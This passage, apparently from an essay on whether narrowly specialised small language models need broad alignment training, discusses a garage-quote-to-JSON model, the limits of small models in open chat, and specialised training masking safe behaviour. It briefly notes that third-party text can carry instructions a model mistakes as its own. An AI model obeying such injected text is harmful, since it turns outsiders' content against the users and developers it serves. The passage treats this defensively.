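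The argument works well for a model that only copies prices from garage quotes into JSON. The developer has already decided what the request means and what a good result looks like, and other software can check the format and the sum. The model cannot threaten the garage if the software accepts only numbers. Broad alignment training might even do harm here, given the drops in IFEval scores.

A model with a narrow job still poses some risks. Because a quote comes from somebody else, it could contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Chen and colleagues had to train Qwen3.5-2B against this failure. A model that reads letters or messages also handles private details. The developer can limit the damage by restricting the model's output and tools, but a model that can send messages or change files needs protection against such failures as well as a reliable format.

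The case is much weaker when people can type whatever they like. The model then has to interpret unclear wording, judge tone and recognise requests that could hurt someone. Few of the requests in InstructGPT's data were easy to check. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends combining small models with larger ones in systems that need open conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise favours small models by default but reserves larger ones for hard cases, including safety-critical judgement. An assistant that must work offline can't pass such cases to a larger model, so it needs the broader training itself.

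A specialised model can also end up in a role its developer did not plan for. If the garage-quote model later gets a chat box, its users will expect it to act like an assistant. Li and colleagues found that specialised training can mask safe behaviour in a medical model too, so the developer would need to test the specialised version again before letting users type freely.
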